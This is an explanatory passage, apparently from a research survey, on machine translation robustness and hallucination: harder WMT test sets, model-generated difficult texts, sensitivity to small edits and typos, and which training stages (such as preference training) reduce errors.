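Low hallucination rates also depend on the test. *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that leading language models had a rate of 0% on established datasets but a significant one on a new benchmark, HalloMTBench. Models that scored 0% on the old tests could therefore still hallucinate, although HalloMTBench was made to expose failures and doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use.

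### Harder tests in 2025 and 2026

The same thing has happened to translation tests in general. The WMT organisers' report on their 2025 competition (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*) is subtitled "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". *North Small Translate* (2026), from the company Cohere, describes an expanded version of the 2024 test as mostly solved by the top systems, and the 2026 test, which uses whole documents, as considerably harder.

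Another approach, used in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts* (2025), is to have a language model write difficult texts by repeatedly querying a translation model and using the results to make its examples harder. The texts remained as varied as natural ones, and they were also difficult for other translation models and in other languages. By contrast, most of the single adjectives that misled one Transformer in 2020 did not mislead another. Difficult texts seem to expose weaknesses that many models share, while the effect of one small edit depends more on the particular model. If so, a fixed list of harmless edits would miss many of a new model's errors, and testers would have to search for new edits for each model.

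WMT also invites researchers to contribute test suites on particular problems. WMT (2026) says in its call that these could reveal serious flaws in language models that high overall quality might hide, and for the first time it allows a custom prompt for every item. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists eight such suites in the conference programme, on topics such as video games, German legal terms, gender bias in Turkish–English translation, and refusals and hallucinations. None of their titles mentions harmless edits to otherwise identical sentences. Outside WMT, the benchmark *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tests how language models handle variants of French inputs.

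Most of the models in these robustness studies are small or have since been replaced, so their rates can't be carried over to the leading models of late 2026. The 19% figure from 2020 comes from a single Transformer, and the prompt study used models from 2024 and early 2025. The leading models are probably much more stable on ordinary sentences, but the comparison between OPUS and NLLB showed that a good score on a translation test doesn't prove this.

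### Which stage of training deserves the credit?

The best clue comes from NLLB, an encoder–decoder model trained, like OPUS, on pairs of sentences and their translations, with no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. NLLB's loss from swapped letters was about 49 points smaller than OPUS's, while GPT-3.5's was 67 points smaller. Most of the gain in tolerance to typing errors was therefore possible without those later training stages. The cause of the rest is unknown because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-3.5.

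The evidence that later training stages help is stronger for hallucinations, because Tang and colleagues measured the rate before and after preference training. There is no comparable measurement for consistency across correct sentences, and recent systems go through so many stages that guessing which ones matter is risky. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a system that went through continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's assessment of its own outputs. Another program then checked the translations. The developers compared versions of the system with progressively more of these parts, but they scored them on translation quality and instruction following rather than consistency. Testing the model saved after each stage on pairs of near-identical sentences would show which stages improve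 consistency, and would take little extra work.

These gains are evidence against the idea that likelihood training itself makes a model fragile. M2M and NLLB both learned from translated text, yet versions of similar size reacted very differently to the same typing errors. Issam and colleagues removed nearly all the damage from wrong articles by changing the training sentences while keeping the same loss. In both cases, the improvement came from the data, the tokens or the details of training rather than from the loss.

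Preference training can reduce hallucinations in a finished system, but it does so by adding a signal that likelihood training lacks. Tang and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with the view that likelihood training alone must produce hallucinations.
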